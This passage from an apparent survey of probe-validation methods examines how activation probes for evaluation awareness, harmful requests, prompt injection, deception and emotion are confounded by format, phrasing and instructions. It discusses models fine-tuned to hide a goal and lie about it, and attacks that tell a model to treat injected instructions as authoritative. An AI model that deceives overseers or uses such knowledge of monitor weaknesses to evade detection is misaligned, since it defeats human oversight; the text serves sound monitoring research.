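The casual evaluation cell is weaker evidence, and Devbunova describes it as an approximation. An opening line of dialogue taken out of its test contains little to indicate that it came from one, so the standard probe's 0.0% there may show only that the lines look like ordinary conversation.

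### What paired training recovers

Paired training shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the evaluation cells from the deployment cells in both formats. The paired probe was tested on the 20% of prompts held out from training, so memorising individual prompts can't explain its score.

It is less clear that the information concerns context. Both evaluation cells come from benchmark datasets and both deployment cells come from ShareGPT, so the source of the text still coincides with the label. In the benchmark format, a language model wrote the deployment prompts, while the evaluation prompts came straight from their datasets. In the casual format, the dialogue lines are shorter than the requests. A probe trained on all four cells could combine several of these cues without detecting evaluation itself.

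One of Devbunova's own results gives a reason to suspect this. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These prompts come from tests, so a probe for evaluation in general should have caught many of them. But they read like requests from a malicious user, so a model might reasonably take them for real use.

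### Whose judgement is the probe supposed to match?

Devbunova labels each prompt by its origin, but a model receives only the text. If someone turns a request into a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the model could reasonably infer that it is a test. A probe that accurately read this inference would make the same "error" as the standard probe.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and used the models' own answers, instead of probes, to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts. It correctly classified over 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in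 that format.

So the model and the standard probe make the same mistake. Format confounds the probe as a measure of where a prompt came from, but the probe may still accurately measure whether the model judges that it is being tested. Devbunova's data can't settle this, because the probe would follow the format whether it tracked the model's judgement or only the format. Telling these apart would require prompts on which the model's judgement and the format disagree.

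Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on reworded questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The rewording reduced one Gemma model's answer accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that the distinction between test and use survives inside the model even when the model no longer expresses it. The experiment shows that the probe relies on something that rewording leaves intact. That could be the distinction between test and use, but rewording also preserves each question's topic, and the topics may differ between the two groups.

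### Larger models mention other cues

Sensitivity to format might be a weakness of small models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by the cue they mentioned. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations cited the task's format or obviously artificial details, such as made-up websites. In the largest models, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% cited a familiar benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose.

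Singh and Chaudhary also used integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the verdict in two Phi-3 models. This method gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real prompt and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token at each step. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. They take this as a sign that larger models process the prompt as a whole.

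The trend is plausible but not established. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that explanations don't always match the computation behind an answer. A signal spread over many tokens could also come from formatting that is equally spread out. Singh and Chaudhary didn't vary format and context independently, so their data don't show what a larger model would do with a user request in benchmark format. By their figures, cues from format and artificial details are still the majority in the largest models they tested.

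### Harmful requests

Probes that detect harmful requests can fail in the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the last token's activation in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections.

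Wang and colleagues then gave the task to a classifier with no access to the models' activations. It used counts of n-grams, which are single words or short sequences of consecutive words, to estimate which collection a prompt came from. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and usually exceeded 95%. Since word counts are nearly enough to pass the test, a high score on it is poor evidence that a probe detects harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes count words too.

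The probes did much worse on unfamiliar collections, where they flagged between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts. A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the probes still scored harmful prompts above harmless ones. But one probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in one unfamiliar collection and none of the harmful prompts in another, so the harmless prompts it flagged scored higher than all of those harmful ones.

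To separate harm from its usual wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the phrasing typical of the harmful collection. The table shows results for probes trained on AdvBench and a harmless collection called Alpaca.

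| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Harmless content, original phrasing: flagged | Harmless content, new phrasing: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the collections and models, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of prompts when the harm was removed but the original phrasing was kept. They flagged few once the phrasing changed as well. The probes also reacted to individual words. They falsely flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

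The experiments cross harm with phrasing but leave out one combination, harmful content in new phrasing. The unfamiliar harmful collections partly fill this gap, although they also differ in topic. Together, the results point more to probes confounded by phrasing than to probes that detect harm only roughly. A rough harm detector would flag too much, but it would still catch harmful prompts from other collections. These probes raise false alarms on familiar phrasing and miss harm in unfamiliar phrasing, like the earlier probe that flagged capitals and missed lower-case bread.

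Wang and colleagues report that the models can do better than the probes. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. This suggests the probes failed to use what the models could work out. However, these figures are for the original prompts, which word counts also separate well, so they don't show that the models would ignore phrasing that misleads the probes.

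### Prompt injection: present or successful

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model processes for someone else. A monitor might be used to detect that the text contains hidden instructions, or that the model is about to follow them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods to see which of these each method tracks.

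- PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-Lens translates activations into words that the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe to look for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far certain attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, turn from the user's instruction to the injected one.
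- Role Confusion measures whether the model represents untrusted text as if it were a system message, which has more authority.
- The exposure probe, from Dong and colleagues, reads the activation just before the model responds and predicts whether the model has encountered an injection.

Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models and used other language models to judge whether each response followed the attacker's instruction. They then calculated separate AUROCs for successful and unsuccessful attacks, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

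| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens are better at detecting attacks that fail, while the other three are better at detecting attacks that succeed. A single overall score would hide this difference. On Gemma, J-Lens has an overall AUROC of 0.711 but is close to chance on successful attacks, which are the ones that do the damage. PIShield has the best overall AUROC, 0.935, but Attention Tracker is better at detecting successful attacks.

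Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model both to recognise and to reject. If so, a method that detects recognition would respond most strongly to attacks that fail, while a method that measures how untrusted text influences the response would respond most strongly to attacks that succeed. The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Like PIShield, it is trained on labels for whether an injection is present, and it also reads the model's state just before the response, but its results show the opposite pattern.

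The attacks weren't crossed, either, so successful and unsuccessful ones may differ in wording, length and source, any of which could affect the scores. To obtain more successes, Gupta and Tembey also modified some failed attacks by adding text that told the model to treat the injected instruction as authoritative. The modified attacks account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a method could be detecting the added text. That text can't be the whole explanation, since only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen contain it and the methods fall into the same two groups there.

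Testing a probe only on attacks holds the presence of an injection fixed. Gupta and Tembey summarise such a test by Qin and colleagues, whose detector separated injected prompts from clean ones perfectly across six models. The same detector's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, while a probe trained on success averaged 0.953. This supports the view that presence and success are different targets, but matched attacks would still be needed to show that the second probe detects the model's compliance rather than a feature of the more effective attacks.

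### Testing vector length

Some cues belong to the activation and not to the text. The most general is length, because a probe could respond to large activations whatever they represent. Any activation h is the product of its length r and a vector u of length 1 that gives its direction:

h = r u

Activation length does not explain every successful probe. In the comparison by Aparin and Gaintseva described earlier, probes on u did about as well as probes on h, while probes on the length r alone stayed near chance. The comparison included Gemma models, whose activations vary in length much more than those of the Llama and Qwen models, so length could have had a larger effect there.

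A probe on u can still be confounded, because multiple-choice layout and alarming vocabulary can each have their own direction, which rescaling does not change. If the format does have a direction, rescaling is unlikely to fix a probe like Devbunova's standard one.

Rescaling also fails to remove the strength of an injected concept. Suppose that an activation h has length r, and an experimenter adds a concept vector of length α at a right angle to it. The cosine of the angle between the result and the concept vector, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when the two point the same way, is

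α / √(r² + α²).

This is 0.45 when α is half of r, 0.71 when α equals r, and 0.97 when α is four times r. Dividing the result by its length doesn't change the angle, so a probe on u can still tell a strong injection from a weak one. To hold strength fixed, the experimenter has to inject different concepts with vectors of equal length and compare the readings.

### Controls for surface differences

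Researchers can't always build all four cells. Tests for benchmark contamination check whether a model's training data contained a benchmark's items. Researchers can use a probe to try to separate the suspect items from reference items the model has never seen, but the two sets will differ in other ways too. Braun cites a case in which a classifier that never queried the model separated such sets well, because they came from different periods.

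The simplest control is length matching, in which the researcher discards items until both sets have the same distribution of lengths, as Devbunova did for her two training cells. Another control is a surface baseline, a probe trained on features that don't depend on what the tested model has memorised. Braun's baseline uses averaged word embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the probability that a different model assigns to the text. Subtracting its accuracy from the main probe's should leave the part that surface features don't account for.

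In simulations with nothing to detect, Braun found that this subtraction produced false alarms 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 98.8% of the time when it had 1,200. A probe with more features learns less reliably from the same number of examples, so the larger baseline was less accurate and the subtraction removed too little.

He proposes a placebo split instead. The researcher splits the unseen reference items into two halves that differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and reference sets do, and trains the same kind of probe to tell the halves apart. Since the model has seen neither half, any success must come from the surface. Braun then compares the two probes layer by layer:

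T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − P_ℓ)

Here A_ℓ is the accuracy of the main probe at layer ℓ, and P_ℓ is the accuracy of the placebo probe. The weights w_ℓ sum to zero, so the statistic depends on how accuracy changes across layers, not on its overall level. In a simulation where surface differences became easier to read at later layers, the placebo reduced false alarms from 71.7% to 5.0%.

The method was less successful on real models. A control estimated from data has its own error, and ignoring that error can make a null result look significant. When Braun repeated the placebo split with different random choices, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the result would vary by chance alone. Once he included this uncertainty, his one apparently significant result (p = 0.0075) was no longer significant (p = 0.0745).

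### Controls for token position

Braun takes activations at the end of the question, before the answer appears. Activations taken after the correct answer can reflect how well the model would have predicted it. Contamination improves a model's answers, so a probe using these later activations might only detect the improved score it was meant to explain.

Using the same position number in every prompt isn't enough, because prompts differ in length. Singh and Chaudhary found that a fixed position often landed on padding (filler that makes all inputs equally long) or on the end-of-text marker. They switched to the closing bracket of the chosen answer, which has the same role in every prompt. Position can also affect the length of the activation vector. Aparin and Gaintseva report that the first token's activations have unusual lengths in Llama and Qwen models, so a probe that compares first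 tokens with later ones could succeed by detecting length alone.

When many examples come from the same text, researchers also have to put them all in either the training data or the test data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from models' written reasoning. They labeled each activation by whether copying it into a run where the model had to answer immediately led to the correct answer. Because activations from the same reasoning are strongly correlated, they tested each probe only on questions whose reasoning was not in its training data. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other.

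A probe can still rely on position when the training and test data come from different questions. If useful activations tended to come late in the reasoning, the probe could learn to recognise lateness in any question. To rule this out, a researcher can compare only activations from the same relative position, or train a classifier on position alone and see how well it does.

### What a crossed design proves

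The data processing inequality gives the exact benefit of crossing. Let T be the target, C the cue and R the probe's output. If the probe responds only to the cue, then R depends on T only through C, and

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; C).

In a balanced crossed test set, the cue contains no information about the target (I(T; C) = 0), so a probe that uses only the cue scores at chance, apart from sampling error. A probe that scores reliably above chance must use something besides the cue. Devbunova's paired probe passes this test when the cue is format.

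The inequality covers only the cues in the design. The text's source, author and topic may still coincide with the target, and each needs its own control. Crossing them all soon becomes impractical because each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of cells, so context, format, source and author would already require 16. A more practical option is to leave a whole dataset out of training and test the probe on it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Fomin in which probes for malicious prompts lost much of their accuracy under this test because they had learned to recognise the datasets.

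Some cells rarely occur in real use. Few users phrase a request as a four-option question, and Devbunova could rewrite only the requests that suited that format. Artificial examples make the comparison possible, but the style of whoever wrote them could predict the label. Having the same language model rewrite the prompts in every cell would prevent this.

Even if a design crossed every cue with the target, it would only test whether a probe detects something as broad as the label. In Devbunova's evaluation cells, school science, mathematics and dialogue all have the same label, so a probe could pass without being able to tell a mathematics exam from a test of deception.

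## Broad labels that cover several states: deception and emotion

A deception probe gives one answer, "deceptive" or "honest", but there are many ways to deceive. A model can state a falsehood, leave out an important fact, exaggerate, or deny knowing how to do something. If these involve different internal states, a single score can hide how well a probe detects each of them. When a test compares every kind of deception with the same honest examples, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

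AUROC = p₁ × AUROC₁ + p₂ × AUROC₂ + …

Here p₁ is the first kind's share of the deceptive examples, and AUROC₁ is the probe's score on that kind alone. Suppose 80% of these examples are outright lies, which the probe detects with an AUROC of 0.98, and 20% are omissions, on which it is at chance. The overall AUROC is 0.88, and a reader can't tell from that score alone that the probe fails on omissions.

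If a probe detects several kinds of deception equally well, the kinds may share a feature that it detects, such as an intention to mislead, or the probe may have learned a separate feature for each kind and added them up. Testing the probe on a kind of deception absent from its training data can help to show which is true. The probe would detect the new kind if it had learned a shared feature, but not if it had only added up features specific to the other kinds.

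### Training a probe with two instructions

Many deception probes follow a recipe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person, and insert the statement as its reply. Then insert the same reply after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
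3. Record the activation at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received.
5. To score a new reply, average over its tokens, again without the last five.

Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still continue with "largest" or "smallest".

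Because the two copies of the reply have the same words, a probe can predict the label only from differences that the instructions cause in the model's state. These could include an intention to deceive, but also the adoption of a disreputable character or a trace of the word "deceptive" that attention has carried forward.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and 34 other phrasings of the general contrast. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies.

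| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Single best probe on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The best single probe gains only 0.032 over the standard one, while matching the probe to the dataset gains 0.108. The second gain is inflated, because the highest of 16 noisy scores will usually beat the average even if the types make no difference. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice, so noise can't explain the whole gain.

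They also generated a new dataset for each deception type. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of these 16 datasets and ranked among the top three probes on 8. Random rankings would place it in the top three on about 3 datasets.

The gain varies greatly between datasets. On one where the model is under pressure to contradict known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On another dataset, where the model is explicitly told to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984, and matching added 0.001.

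These results suggest that "deception" covers more than one state, though far fewer than 16. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave nearly the same readings, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. The name "forgery" is therefore much more specific than what that probe measures. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes partly capture a shared signal.

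### Does the probe detect intent?

Natarajan and colleagues go further and claim that these probes capture an intent to deceive rather than content. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, training facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The results were similar in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (71.0% and 4.5%).

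A factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the experimenters vary it. The training facts varied in subject and sentence structure but were all statements of fact, so their small share shows only that these differences matter little. It can't show how a probe would behave if it were trained on replies that were sales pitches or excuses. The large share for instructions isn't evidence that the probe detects intent, because a probe that detected only the instruction would also depend heavily on its wording.

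In one of Natarajan and colleagues' own examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. They suggest that the overt-lie probe may depend more on whether the stated facts are correct, which would mean that it responds at least partly to content.

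Kumar (2026) tests the claim more directly in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. He instructed Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes on the last token of each answer. When told to answer falsely, the models may still have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of cases. Kumar measured how well the probes separated these correct answers, and separately the lies, from honest answers. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the correct answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.998 and 0.999.

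The probe therefore detects something that accompanies the instruction, whether or not a lie follows. Kumar thinks this makes it more likely that the probe detects the prompt than that it detects intent, but doesn't rule out intent. A model that answered correctly because it tried to lie and failed may still have intended to lie. But if the model disregarded the instruction, a probe for intent should not have detected anything. A test that separates intent from instruction needs models that deceive without being told to.

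### Uncertainty and style

A probe could also succeed by detecting uncertainty. Kumar cites Dombrowski and Corlouer's finding that lying models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which raises the entropy. He estimated this entropy at the probe's own layer with the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate activation into provisional predictions of the next token. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between entropy and probe score never exceeded 0.454 in size, and its sign changed from case to case. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so these probes do not rely on entropy.

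The style of the answers has a much larger effect. Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, formal, poetic and sarcastic, and again compared honest with deceptive answers. In the largest model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485 for a probe trained without such examples. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.983.

Much of that apparent recovery comes from a change of layer. Kumar chose a new layer for the second experiment, and at that layer the original probe already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Training on varied data raised the average to 0.983 and helped especially with sarcasm (0.793 to 0.932). The better probe could still be detecting the instruction, in a way that holds across styles.

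Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception, because probes limited to the direction along which activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five such directions scored at least 0.91. But a linear probe with five inputs still computes one weighted sum, so each of the higher-scoring probes also uses a single direction.

His transfer results are stronger evidence that the label covers several states. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.460 on deception in role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Retraining at the layer that suited the target dataset didn't improve transfer on average.

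### False statements in role-play

When a model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, the statement is false but may not be a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used such cases to test eight earlier probes and their own chat version of one of them. They wrote instructions for 15 personas, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard, and asked yes-or-no questions where the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts. For each question, they collected a true answer from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model playing the persona.

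In the first test, each answer comes after the instruction that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the persona. In the second, both answers come after the same persona instruction, and only the answers differ.

In three further tests, the true answer conflicts with another cue. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes more probable. In the belief test, the instruction describes a character who privately believes the false answer but needn't say so. In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An AUROC of 1 means the probe always rates the true answer as more honest.

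| Source of the probe and its training contrast | Separate instructions | Same persona | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Zou: honest or untruthful instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill: characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
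| Cooney: model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy: true or false reply to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks and Bürger: true or false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| MacDiarmid: "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
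| Goldowsky-Dill: "yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill's first probe and Cooney's probe did well with separate instructions but fell below chance once both answers followed the persona's instruction. They had relied on the instruction or on something correlated with it. On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below chance except Goldowsky-Dill's last one, which gave reversed readings on other tests. Most of these probes scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets as more deceptive than an incorrect answer in the right brackets.

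Whether a high score under the same persona is desirable depends on the probe's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a part. They reason that a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's motive. By that definition, the probe from Cundy, the chat version from Marks and Bürger, and the new probe do well. But these three flag false statements as lies, which is a problem for a user who wants to know whether the model is trying to deceive someone. The test can't show whether any probe separates false statements from attempts to deceive, because it includes no sincere mistakes and no deception through true statements.

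The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" where the correct answer was yes. In those examples the true answer went against the instruction and was improbable, so the probe could not identify it by compliance or likelihood. Its perfect results on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the personas is better evidence that it detects truth.

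Other confounds probably remain. On a Gemma 4 model, Cooney's probe was almost perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.171 under the same persona.

### Broader data and more complex probes

The best evidence that a general lie detector is possible comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a dataset of 163,016 varied transcripts, about 153,000 of which form the full training set. It also narrows the target from deception to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading but true statements and does not depend on intent.

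Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer may be honest or deceptive, and so may the reply to the follow-up:

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | true | false |
| Deceptive | false | true |

If the four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" predicts whether the reply is false. As in the earlier "exactly one of bread and ocean" example, a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined the two facts.

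One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the same denial from two of these models, only one of which had the goal it denied. With the models' written reasoning removed, the text didn't show which denial was false, but a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.995. The lie came from fine-tuning, so the probe can't have been detecting an instruction to deceive.

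The two models also differ in their weights, so a probe might respond to some other effect of the fine-tuning. That would have to be a coincidence, however, since the probe's training data contained no such models. Another test compared denials within the same model, setting those about its real goal against those about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, but only 0.63 for the weakest. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, which may have removed the harder cases.

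On this task, at least, the probe offered no clear advantage over asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and measuring the probability that it would say yes. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the model's answer probabilities.

One model had a hidden goal only with business customers. The probe detected its false denials to these customers (0.997) but mostly didn't flag the same denials to free users, with whom the model behaved normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe tracks what the current persona takes to be true, which von Klinski and colleagues would count as a failure.

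The probes may have succeeded more because of the data than because of their complexity. The most complex probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers at once. But on politically sensitive questions, which Chinese models often answer falsely, simple linear probes also scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also found no consistent benefit from more complex probes. They added products of pairs of features to a linear probe, which should help if deception appears only in combinations of features. Average AUROC fell from 0.47 to 0.42 on a Mistral model and rose from 0.49 to 0.54 on a Gemma model.

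The results also support the view that models represent different kinds of lies differently. On the Mistral model, linear probes scored 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity, but 0.13 to 0.14 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on these denials scored about 0.95, so the activations did separate false denials from honest answers.

Moustafa and colleagues never got their best result from mixing three types of lie in the training data, unlike Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used a broad mixture. But Moustafa and colleagues drew only 1,000 examples from their source of mixed lies, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The studies don't rule out a good general detector of knowing falsehoods, but they don't show that all deception shares one internal state.

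### Emotion vectors

Emotions pose the same problem with many more labels. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

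Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, covering all 171 emotions in each of 100 situations. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged Gemma's activations over the stories about that emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. He then removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The direction in which the vectors vary most accounts for 26.7% of the variance. It runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. Vectors for related emotions point in nearly the same direction. The cosine is 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" (an angle of about 9 degrees) and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy".

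Hollowell presents these neighbours as evidence that the map is meaningful, since similar emotions should have similar vectors. But this closeness also makes it hard to identify a specific emotion, because a high reading for "afraid" will nearly always come with a high reading for "scared". In ordinary text, too, emotions with similar vectors tended to have high readings on the same tokens.

Part of this closeness comes from the stories' vocabulary. When Hollowell repeated the procedure with only the embeddings of the input words, the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.960. The stories avoid naming their emotion, but stories about fear share many other words. The embeddings also partly captured the pleasantness ratings, with a correlation of 0.48. The contrast between calm and excited emotions was mostly absent from the embeddings (0.18) and became clear only in later layers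 (0.67), so the network's own processing contributes more to this contrast than to pleasantness.

Researchers often interpret a vector by looking at the tokens with the highest readings. For at least 52% of Hollowell's vectors, the highest reading fell on a token that expresses no concept by itself. Negative contractions such as "didn't" were among the tokens with high readings. Even in documents that named the emotion, the highest reading fell on its name only 6.1% of the time.

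Such peaks are poor evidence for the vector's label, since a reader who sees only the top token often couldn't guess the emotion. But they don't prove that the vector is wrong, because attention can carry the mood of a sentence to a later token. Hollowell cites work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that models gather sentiment at punctuation marks and names.

### Comparing a concept with its nearest neighbours

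The cosines suggest a stricter test of an emotion probe: compare each emotion with those closest to it instead of with neutral text. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Let every emotion be a vector of length 1, let neutral text be zero, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. If two states lie a distance g apart along the direction that a probe reads, then

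AUROC = Φ(g / (0.2 × √2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the emotion's own vector serves as the probe, g is 1 against neutral text and 1 − c against another emotion, where c is the cosine between the two. The best possible linear probe for a pair of emotions reads along the difference between them, and for that probe g = √(2 − 2c). With Hollowell's cosines, this gives:

| Comparison | Cosine | Emotion's own vector | Best linear probe |
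|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid and neutral | – | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Afraid and scared | 0.987 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Afraid and terrified | 0.933 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Infatuated and aroused | 0.548 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

In this calculation, the "afraid" vector separates fear from neutral text almost perfectly but barely separates "afraid" from "scared". The figures are only illustrative, because real noise varies by direction and real vectors differ in length. But they show that a good score against neutral text is little evidence that a vector identifies a specific emotion. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions doesn't solve this, because it removes what they all have in common but not what "afraid" shares with "scared".

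The test itself has four steps.

1. Rank the other concepts by the cosine between their vectors and the target's. Where vectors aren't available, correlate the probes' scores on the same texts, as Natarajan and colleagues did.
2. Collect texts for the target and its nearest neighbours that match in topic, length and format. Hollowell's stories already suit this, since each situation appears with every emotion.
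3. Keep some topics out of the training data, and use them to measure the AUROC between the target and each neighbour separately. Report the lowest value along with the average.
4. Measure the AUROC against neutral text as well. A large difference means that much of the original score came from a broad aspect, such as unpleasantness.

The lowest value indicates how specific the probe's name should be. A probe that separates fear from anger and sadness, but not "afraid" from "scared", can fairly be called a fear probe. Failing to separate near-synonyms matters little, particularly if human readers can't tell the stories apart either. It matters more when people would act differently on the two labels.

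Tests of a deception probe should include states that resemble lying but call for a different response, such as an honest mistake, a character's line in a story, a true answer given despite an instruction to lie, and an honest refusal to reveal something. Tests of a "white lie" probe should also include evasions and exaggerations, because the probes for those types gave nearly the same readings as the white lie probe. Natarajan and colleagues' generated datasets compare each type of deception only with honest replies, so a probe can pass by detecting a signal that all the types share.

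Comparing two models that make the same denial, one truthfully and one falsely, is already a test of this kind, because the identical true denial is the honest case most similar to the false one. But it covers only one such case, and a probe that passes it may still flag a novelist's dialogue as deceptive.

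## Interventions that test what a probed direction carries

A probe can extract information that the network does not use, because it can read any direction in an activation, including those that do not affect later layers.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny network where this happens. The input is a single number x, the hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

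y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

A probe on h₁ predicts x perfectly, but h₁ has a weight of zero in the output. The second number, h₂, could change the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input through to the output.

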